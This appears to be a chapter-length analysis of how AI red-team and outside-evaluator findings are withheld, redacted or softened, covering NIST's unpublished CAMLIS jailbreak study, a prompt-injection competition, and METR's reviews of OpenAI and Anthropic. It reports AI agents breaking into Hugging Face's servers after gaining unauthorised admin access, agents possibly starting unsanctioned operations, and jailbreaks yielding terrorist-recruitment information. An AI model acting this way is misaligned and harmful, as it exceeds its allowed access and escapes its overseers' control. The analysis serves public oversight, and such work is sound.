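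Four companies applied to have their systems tested. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a Wired investigation, identifies the systems as Meta's Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Two teams of testers attacked the systems in six risk categories drawn from NIST AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, and judged how useful the guide was for red-teaming.

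Testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. Testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to be useful. The published accounts leave out the number of attempts and the severity of each flaw, which a full report could have included, so the count alone doesn't show how unsafe the systems were.

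The testers helped to write that report. In the post *unofficial publication* (September 2025), the same blogger said the report documented the vulnerabilities and the testers' methods, and "was never published". The blogger welcomed Wired's August 2025 article as a substitute.

No official version appears to have come out since. According to The Decoder, the exercise was part of NIST's ARIA programme. NIST's report on the ARIA pilot covers the meal, travel and television scenarios, however, and its list of ARIA documents in June 2026 included nothing about CAMLIS. The organisers, Kennedy and colleagues, discussed the exercise at a CAMLIS workshop a year later, in 2025. Their paper contains none of the findings, and in it they call the sponsor "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thank their colleagues at NIST in the acknowledgements.

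Some decision makers learned about the flaws without the report. At the event, the blogger met people from NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office, along with engineers from Microsoft and Meta. Company representatives were there while the testers worked, so a developer could have begun repairs that week. Legislators, customers and developers of similar products lost most when the report stayed private. They could not learn, for example, that a safeguard tested mainly in English might fail in Gujarati.

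### Why the report may have stayed private

Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that NIST withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected that officials were wary of its links to diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce, which oversees it, declined to comment. The blogger noted that it was January 2025 and told readers to "draw your own conclusions", but did not claim to know who made the decision.

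The new administration's AI action plan, published in July 2025, called for red-teaming similar to that in the unpublished report. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The plan doesn't rule out political caution in January, because officials then had to guess what their next superiors would want. Prendergast's model of yes-men requires only that employees have a belief about their boss's opinion. The officials may have correctly expected the administration to dislike parts of the framework but wrongly expected it to object to the tests.

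A former NIST staff member told Wired that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on tobacco and climate change. If that is right, the change of president doesn't fully explain the withholding. Slow approval and political caution could also have combined to prevent release. Even without deliberate delay, a report that spends six weeks waiting for signatures in December will reach its last reader under a new government.

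Staff changes could have had a similar effect, because a report can stall when the people who would argue for its release leave. Reva Schwartz, the first author of ARIA's planning documents in 2024, was working for a private firm when she co-wrote the 2025 paper with Kennedy. However, no source reports that staff changes stalled the release in this case.

NIST may also have had a reason to dislike the report that was unrelated to the election. The testers called some of the categories in AI 600-1 too vague only a few months after NIST published it, and an agency that wants companies to adopt its guide may not welcome that criticism. But none of Wired's sources, as The Decoder reports them, gave this explanation. NIST had also asked the testers to assess the guide, and it could have revised the guide in response.

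The risk of releasing dangerous details is a poor explanation for keeping the whole report private. The prompts that got Llama to discuss joining terrorist groups might have helped someone, at least until Meta fixed the problem, but NIST could have removed them and still published the categories, the counts and the criticism of its guide. The companies may have objected to being named beside the flaws. NIST could have called them A, B, C and D, as it did in the ARIA report.

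NIST's later ARIA pilot report offers a rough comparison. NIST published it under the Trump administration and kept the sentence explaining that the meal planner stood in for risks "such as harmful bias". By November 2025, then, a mention of bias was not enough to stop a report, although officials may have been more nervous in January. The pilot report was also much less awkward to publish, because it named no company, focused on measurement methods and contained nothing as alarming as advice on joining a terrorist group.

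In the same period, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published security flaws in the models of a named foreign developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* cites the agency's earlier finding that DeepSeek's models were more easily tricked than leading American ones into sending phishing emails and running malware. This resembles the comparison that the counterfactual test requires, because a US agency published a foreign rival's flaws, but it isn't a close match. DeepSeek did not volunteer for the test as the CAMLIS companies did, and CAISI's leaders had settled into their jobs.

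Political caution is the best-supported explanation, because several people gave it and the timing fits. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources in one news investigation, and no public document shows who made the decision. It is also unclear whether officials objected to the report's results or to its subject. A report organised around NIST's Biden-era guide might have gone unpublished even if the four systems had resisted every attack. If so, officials filtered it for its subject, and they would have treated an equally sound report differently if it covered a subject the new administration liked, such as weapons.

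### Who sees the data first

Companies have had early access to the data since the first large exercise. In August 2023, Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit SeedAI and AI Village held a contest at DEF CON. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* describes it as the first public red-teaming of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The organisers wanted ordinary people's experience to inform judgements about bias and other social harms, which depend heavily on context. The companies that provided the models received the data first, and the public report followed in 2024.

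Giving a company early access to findings is reasonable when a flaw could help an attacker, as with coordinated disclosure in security bounties. Delaying publication is harder to justify when the flaw is a stereotype or a false statement, because users will encounter it whether or not anyone publishes it. Early access also gives the company time to prepare its response. By the time a report comes out, the company can truthfully say it has replaced the model, and readers can't tell whether the new one has the same flaw.

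Seeing the data early doesn't give a company a veto if the organisers have already promised to publish on a certain date. The company can only use the time to make repairs. But a sponsor that must approve the text and has no deadline can stop publication without formally refusing, as may have happened with the CAMLIS report.

Some developers now help analyse the results. The AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents through prompt injection. Gray Swan then worked on a research paper with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. CAISI advised on the method and will receive data from the competition, including the testers' attack strategies.

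Testers broke all 13 models at least once, but readers can learn little about any one model from this headline result. If the testers spread their attempts evenly, each model faced about 19,000. Even a model that failed on only one attack in 5,000 would then have had about a 98% chance of failing at least once. CAISI also reports that attack success rates differed sharply between models, and that more capable models were not always safer. Its post doesn't name the models, so readers need the research paper to compare them.

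In the analysis, attacks that worked against the more robust models were particularly likely to work against weaker ones. Publishing the exact text of such an attack could therefore endanger products that were not in the competition, which is a good reason to keep it private. Publishing each model's failure rate carries much less risk, and would help a company decide which model to trust with its email.

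The Pentagon has sponsored similar exercises for its own use. In January 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a pilot, run with Humane Intelligence, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models. They tested the models for two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions through a chatbot, and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The announcement did not name the models, so a civilian hospital could not tell from it whether the findings applied to a model it was considering.

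The Pentagon may have less reason than a developer to hide red-team findings from its own decision makers, because it is a potential customer and would have to deal with the consequences if a chatbot gave soldiers bad medical advice. Its interest in telling the public is weaker, particularly if publication would embarrass a supplier or reveal a weakness in a system it plans to use.

The exercises since 2024 followed no common rule about names:

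| Exercise | Did the published results name the systems? | What the sponsor or organisers published |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot | No | Combined totals and example scores for applications A, B and C |
| CAMLIS | No official results, but the press identified all four | Nothing from the finished report |
| Singapore, 2024 | Yes, but the quantitative findings were not split by model | Flagged and accepted responses by language and type of bias |
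| Singapore, 2026 | The applications were simulated | Initial observations, with a full report promised for later in 2026 |
| Gray Swan competition | In the research paper, but not in CAISI's post | Attack results for 13 models |
| Pentagon medical pilot | No | A total of over 800 possible weaknesses and biases |

### Whose purposes the exercises serve

Everyone involved in a public exercise can gain something even if the public learns little. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and studied three public events to examine how such exercises could serve a wider purpose. They argue that red-teaming in the public interest must go beyond testing systems companies have already built and consider the many ways the public can help evaluate harm.

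The 2024 exercises met that standard only in part. Singapore came closest, because experts from each country chose the types of bias that worried them most before the testing began. Indian participants added caste, which a common American test of bias leaves out, and South Koreans added physical appearance. In the ARIA pilot, NIST chose the scenarios and the companies chose which applications to submit. At CAMLIS, the testers could at least criticise the list of risks, but the report containing their criticism was not published.

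Kennedy and colleagues plausibly argue that a public partner makes an exercise serve the public better and helps smaller companies that can't afford expert testing. The companies at CAMLIS got two days of skilled attacks on their products, and NIST got to try out its guide. Among the testers, the blogger called the event exhilarating and valued the contacts it brought. None of these benefits depended on publication, so no participant had a strong reason to insist on it.

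A government partner can also make publication less likely. An agency answers to political leaders, who can change during a project. By contrast, a company that suppresses a report risks its reputation with customers, and a nonprofit organiser working alone can publish when it is ready. Humane Intelligence worked with a government on all three exercises and, like any evaluator that hopes to be hired again, may hesitate to publish against its partner's wishes. The public accounts don't show whether Humane Intelligence had the right to publish the CAMLIS report itself.

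Before testing starts, organisers and the sponsor could agree to set a publication date, limit removals to dangerous details and personal data, and let the organisers release the report themselves if the sponsor hasn't responded by the deadline. Some companies might refuse to lend their models on those terms. The organisers could offer them anonymity, as long as the report still gave each model's results separately, with the number of attempts.

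## What companies can remove from outside evaluators' reports

Specialist evaluators under contract can examine unreleased models and internal records that contest participants never see, but they accept limits on what they may publish. Most of these contracts are secret, though the nonprofit METR describes many of its terms in its reports. METR also admits that wanting to keep companies' cooperation has affected what it wrote.

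### Five contract terms

Suppose the email company brings in an evaluator, who repeats the sixty trials and again counts fourteen false confirmations. Five kinds of contract term could determine who learns about them:

- A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids the evaluator to reveal confidential information. It might cover only how the company trained the assistant, or everything the evaluator saw.
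- A right of approval lets the company decide whether the report comes out at all.
- A right of redaction lets the company remove parts of the report, such as the number of failures.
- A defined scope works as it does in a bug bounty, and could keep the evaluator from running the sixty trials at all.
- A right to withdraw lets the company leave before publication and take its confidential results with it.

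A company can benefit from these rights without using them. An evaluator who knows the company can block a report may soften the first draft, and the published version would then show no sign of interference. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's influence.

### When OpenAI had to approve the text

In November 2025, METR published a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information with METR.

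METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check METR's report only for confidential material and would not change its conclusions about risk. METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone after the review. It could publish anything that depended only on access the public now has, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the report as robust oversight.

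OpenAI's restraint is hard to interpret because the company had little reason to block the report. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, in line with earlier progress. The informal understanding would have been really tested only if METR had found the model dangerous.

Confidentiality also kept readers from checking part of METR's reasoning. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Its worst-case projection for OpenAI's models in April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes, and it adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours. METR was more confident in that limit because of information OpenAI had shared privately, so readers could not judge whether the added confidence was justified.

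A company can influence a report by what it tells the evaluator as well as by what it cuts. METR relied on several assurances from OpenAI, including that the company knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these assurances, but it published a summary of them, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI said with any contrary evidence that later comes out.

The schedule was also tight, which can keep findings out of a report without any redaction because the evaluator has no time to make them. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November. Eight days later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after that warning.

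OpenAI set some of the limits on METR's GPT-5 report, but METR also set one itself. It considered whether the model might sabotage work inside an AI company but left that question out this time, partly because a convincing answer might require much closer cooperation with the developer.

### The right to leave silently

METR had more freedom in its next large project. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models write as they work through a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind, but could not make them highly resistant to security measures.

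No company had the right to approve that conclusion. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but did not ask for permission to publish.

However, a company could leave the project silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. METR names four participants, and readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. If five companies had risk scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 out of 10 and the one with the 9 left, the average would fall from 4.6 to 3.5, and nobody outside would know why. As in Dye's model, a company with bad results could pass for one that had never taken part.

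A company might also use the exit option as leverage without leaving. If METR wanted to keep an embarrassing detail in the report, the company could threaten to withdraw, and METR would have to weigh that detail against everything else it had learned at the company. METR does not report any such threat. It says it offered the option because its work depends on good relationships with companies, and because some of the four might have refused to join otherwise. METR could have kept the option and still told readers how many companies used it.

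The same concern for relationships affected the wording. METR left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. The companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR marked a redaction only when it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

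Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normally good editing. Under the counterfactual test, it becomes selective filtering if METR would have kept an equally weak and marginal claim that was flattering. METR does not say whether it would have, but it gives the need for good relationships as its reason, which suggests that it held flattering claims to a lower standard. The effect may have been small, and readers know about it only because METR disclosed it. Other evaluators may make the same compromises without disclosing them.

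A commenter on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true of any one company, although all four must have seen some benefit in taking part. METR wants clearer standards in future assessments for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Two reviews of one Anthropic report

An evaluator can also let readers see what a company changed after hearing criticism. METR did this when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report where the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development.

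METR published two versions of its review. The original covers Anthropic's text as METR first received it, and the updated version covers the text with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Both have an appendix that sets out the differences, and METR recommends reading the original. METR also promised a further review if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinion.

In its original review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including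 its own tests of the model.

Most evaluators send their draft to the company so it can correct errors. This improves accuracy, but it also keeps readers from seeing how many errors the company made. If METR had published only the updated review, Anthropic could have corrected its text first, and readers might never have learned about the miscounted answer. Publishing both versions avoids this problem and has little downside.

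This was a fairly easy test of Anthropic's openness because METR accepted the main conclusion. A company may be less comfortable with two public versions of a review that calls its model dangerous.

### OpenAI's choice of questions and dates

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher on contract to METR. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, with a detailed timeline of its drafts, data requests and redactions. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 of free model use.

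The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had already suggested for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer could help people design safer tests, but the question also gave OpenAI a chance to share the blame with the test's designers.

METR had suggested three other topics that the agreement left out:

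- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour had arisen in training

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely continue would probably care more about these topics than about several of the seven questions.

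OpenAI set the dates as well, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to a particular internal system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's evidence was consistent with the end date, but METR could not check the start date because that was also out of scope.

OpenAI itself disclosed events outside those dates at a security conference on 5 August, describing related behaviour going back to May and further damage to its own systems after 13 July. But METR had no mandate to check those claims, and it did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this 37-page report omitted the prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. It also contained none of the example messages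 that OpenAI's staff had shown at the conference.

### Two days on site become six

METR originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. It started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more during the visit and, late on the last day, a full copy of the main collection of messages the agents had exchanged. METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the data were.

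OpenAI chose those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That was a poor way to get a representative sample, but it would tend to find the most damaging records, so it doesn't look like an attempt to make the company look good.

On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a list of the data it would need to confirm that it had seen everything relevant. It also offered to continue without the data if the report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to gather the data, and invited METR back for two more days.

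During the second visit, METR sampled 100 messages at random and found 15 that concerned Hugging Face. It could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript it had. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI collected about 1,200 transcripts, using a simple search similar to one METR had outlined, and invited the investigators back.

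| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, rising to about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The two estimates are only roughly comparable, because the 30% refers to messages about the attack and the 90% to all messages in the main collection. Even so, the improvement was large. METR based all of the graphs and most of the analysis in its final report on data from the third visit.

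OpenAI deserves credit for continuing after the first visit, when it could easily have stopped because METR had offered to publish with the gaps described. It produced the best evidence that its own data were incomplete, then supplied more data. By the end, it also let METR process the records ten times faster than at the start.

But METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill for these improvements. If OpenAI had refused a third visit, METR would have had to publish a report based on about one-third of the relevant activity. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, which OpenAI's own researchers could no longer access either. To read so much material, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model involved in the incident, and warned that it could not rule out deception by this model.

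### What OpenAI cut

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Between 2 and 24 August, it commented on METR's drafts four times and asked for redactions at least three of those times.

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. OpenAI had a plausible commercial reason, since competitors can learn from a model's raw reasoning. METR chose the 30 excerpts it considered most important and paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets.

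A limit on the number of excerpts is less open to abuse than a right to choose which ones to remove. METR could use its 30 excerpts on the most damaging material, so the limit by itself did not favour findings the company would welcome. But it weakened the evidence, because readers can't check a paraphrase of a cryptic passage without the original text. METR was too unsure of the meaning of at least one passage to paraphrase it, so it left the wording out, and readers couldn't try to interpret it themselves.

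OpenAI redacted the explanation for one of METR's estimates. METR first calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time from its records, but it thought this figure was too high and estimated 3–4% instead. The difference hardly affects the findings, though a similar redaction could matter a great deal in a dispute over a failure rate. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model, and METR marked that gap in the text.

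METR states on the first page of its report that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can therefore expect a note wherever OpenAI removed something that METR considered important to its conclusions. OpenAI may also have made unmarked cuts that METR considered unimportant.

Whether missing information is important in this sense depends on the scope of the evaluation. An evaluator who has agreed not to ask how a behaviour arose could truthfully say that missing details about training were unimportant to its conclusions, even though someone trying to prevent the next incident might consider those details the most important.

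The statement gives METR some bargaining power. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR acknowledge the gap, METR could have qualified the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. An evaluator that doesn't include such statements would have to accept the cut or refuse to publish.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
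|---|---|---|---|
| Could a company block the report? | Yes, where conclusions depended on non-public information | No | Not stated |
| What could it redact? | Confidential information, by informal understanding | Non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Could it withdraw? | Not stated | Yes, silently | Not stated |

### How future access affected METR's judgement

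In response to OpenAI's comments, METR corrected errors in its report and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The redaction statement does not cover such edits.

In a footnote, METR says it knew that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It admits that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its main claims and conclusions.

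METR was not being paid, so the admission suggests that evaluators can feel pressure to soften reports even when they have no fee to lose. METR's motive was partly public-spirited, because the public would learn less about the next incident if companies stopped inviting investigators. But the same argument could justify softening almost any report, especially the most damaging ones, because those are the most likely to make a company refuse next time.

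In a 9 September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that the company might have limited the audit. Citing *The New York Times*, the office said OpenAI had dictated the terms, provided data on only one week and limited other access. The agreed period was 18 days, but almost all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later, so the claim about one week of data is close to accurate.

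METR's defence is that OpenAI brought outsiders into a live investigation, answered questions openly and shared more data when asked, which METR considers a strong precedent. The timeline supports that defence for the main week, since METR ended up with nearly all of the relevant records. The objection to the scope still stands, because METR could not have used more transcripts from the same week to tell whether the incident was part of a longer pattern.

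### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

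Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's stated reason for dismissing her was accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

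In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They said colleagues were now afraid to speak up. They worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI rejects this account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the company's claim that a thorough investigation found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not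 about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations. It may have legitimate reasons, since describing a leak in detail can make it worse, and employers often avoid discussing former staff. But outsiders can't judge whether the penalty fitted the conduct without knowing what the conduct was.

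Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

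If the report about Signal is right, OpenAI may have objected to how the researchers communicated rather than to anything in particular they said. A company has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outside investigators, especially when it has negotiated a right to redact what those investigators publish. Disappearing messages make it harder for the researchers to prove their innocence, but using them does not prove that anyone leaked anything, and METR's contact at OpenAI would naturally have talked to METR's investigators. Wang's account of the email access, if complete, also counts against the idea that contact with METR explains all three dismissals, though the public evidence doesn't settle why they happened.

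Other employees may become more cautious whatever the true reason was, particularly if they can't tell which conduct was unacceptable. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used their answers to understand how the company had put the data together. If an employee decides it is safer to answer only the exact question, an evaluator may never learn which records to request. The evaluator could then truthfully report that the company had redacted nothing.

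OpenAI did not end its work with METR, one of the embedded assessors it named in November. That alone does not show how much METR will be able to see or publish.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals in a letter dated 29 October. Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

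In the letter, the lawmakers also cite a *New York Times* report that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied on 31 August to an earlier letter about the incident. They could not have learned about the problem from METR's report five days earlier, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards.

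## How test findings enter launch decisions

Before a company releases a model, its staff summarize the test results for the people who approve the launch, and again for the system card. Either summary can leave out the detail that made a finding worrying, even if every sentence in it is true.

### From test results to a system card

A launch summary has to combine different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check on a ChatGPT update: automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on use by experienced staff, safety evaluations, and trials with a small number of users. For OpenAI's most advanced models, a group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, according to its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging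 Face incident.

An average can hide a finding from a launch committee. Suppose the email company combines the tester's 60 trials, 14 of which failed, with 940 easier ones, in which the assistant makes nine false confirmations. The total is 23 failures in 1,000, so the assistant scores 97.7% and passes a launch standard of 95%. A committee member who sees only that score can't tell that the assistant failed 23% of the time on one kind of request.

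The system card can leave out more detail, because the company writes it for the public. The sentence "The assistant met our reliability standard" would be accurate, but customers wouldn't learn what the standard was.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI could not withdraw the model once it was out, so before the release its researchers tried to build a dangerous version themselves. They trained a copy further to stop it refusing harmful requests and to make it better at biology and hacking. They then checked whether it reached "High" capability, the level in OpenAI's safety framework for models that could add to severe risks.

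OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and another outside expert, Daniel Kang, to criticise the method. They read an early draft of the research paper and had an hour to question its authors. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Both the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that judged the tests, received them.

OpenAI had narrowed what METR could usefully recommend. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either add a test or improve elicitation (getting a model to show its full abilities). OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines included mitigations, or ways to reduce the danger, but the final version left them out.

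METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also did not ask what might happen if someone with more resources than its imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and published the result. So the reviewers could point out a weak test, but advising a three-month delay would have been out of scope. A time limit makes sense when a launch is close, but it rules out the slowest and most expensive checks, such as watching novices attempt real laboratory work with the model's help.

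### Reconciling the two counts

According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | Others adopted | All adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
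| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

The ninth is probably METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists it as implemented, while METR counts it as only partly addressed. OpenAI had explained why it used ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can fix faulty laboratory procedures, but had not published the scores at which it would call a model High. It told METR it decided through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

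OpenAI had to approve METR's review before publication, and its one material edit concerned this same recommendation. METR had mentioned differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it treats drafts as confidential. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's policy would also cover a flattering comparison, but readers still can't find out what OpenAI changed between the draft and the published paper.

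In the model card, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from the three reviewers, including 9 of 12 urgent ones, but gives no separate total for METR. If each recommendation came from only one reviewer, these totals don't fit METR's count of 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, because the other two reviewers would have made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged recommendations that several reviewers made, and counted a merged recommendation as urgent if any of them had marked it urgent.

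### Why the adoption rate doesn't prove bias

OpenAI adopted eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the six urgent ones. One would expect roughly that from a company that was short of time and dealt with the important ones first. The only mitigation was out of scope by then, and METR had given it a low priority. Recommendations also differ from findings, since a reviewer can suggest a dozen worthwhile improvements without expecting the company to make them all.

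The difference between types of recommendation could easily be due to chance. OpenAI adopted seven of the 13 recommendations about elicitation and additional tests. If it had picked seven of them at random, it would have chosen five or more about elicitation roughly 21% of the time.

OpenAI also took some advice that could have made the release harder to defend. On METR's recommendation, it added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the dangerous copy's training data. This could have raised the copy's score on ProtocolQA and brought it closer to High, so a company that only wanted a clean result would have had a reason to refuse.

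Seventeen recommendations are too few for the matched pairs the counterfactual test requires. A high adoption rate wouldn't prove that a company treats recommendations fairly either, because the company could accept 16 small improvements and reject the one that might stop a release.

OpenAI's refusal to publish its criteria therefore deserves more attention than the total. An earlier model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. One outside reviewer urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it was an imperfect guide to real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

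OpenAI's decision to keep ProtocolQA, a test that models fail, was defensible and possibly convenient. If a model has to beat experts on every test to count as High, keeping ProtocolQA makes High harder to reach. But dropping it might have changed nothing, since every model also fell short on a new troubleshooting test that OpenAI had added. Outsiders can't tell whether keeping it made a difference without knowing how OpenAI combines the scores.

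### What the model card kept

The gpt-oss card is easier to check than most, because METR published its own review of the same work. Comparing the two shows what OpenAI kept, softened and left out of its account:

| Subject | METR's review | OpenAI's model card |
|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted | 8 of 17, by type and urgency | Kept, but combined for all three reviewers |
| Graphs showing how results improve with more attempts | Requested for biology and hacking tests, supplied for one test | Softened: listed as added for both |
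| Criteria for High capability | Partly addressed, with thresholds still secret | Softened: listed as clarified |
| Limits on the review | 14 business days, no mitigations, no view on release | Left out |
| Rejected advice | Counted by type | Reasons given for three urgent items, with eight others left undescribed |

The start of the card gives a more favorable impression than the full text. OpenAI mentions "the external feedback we received and incorporated" there, but discloses only later that it acted on half of the recommendations. It also writes that it engaged the experts to "review and validate" its method, whereas METR describes a deliberately narrow review.

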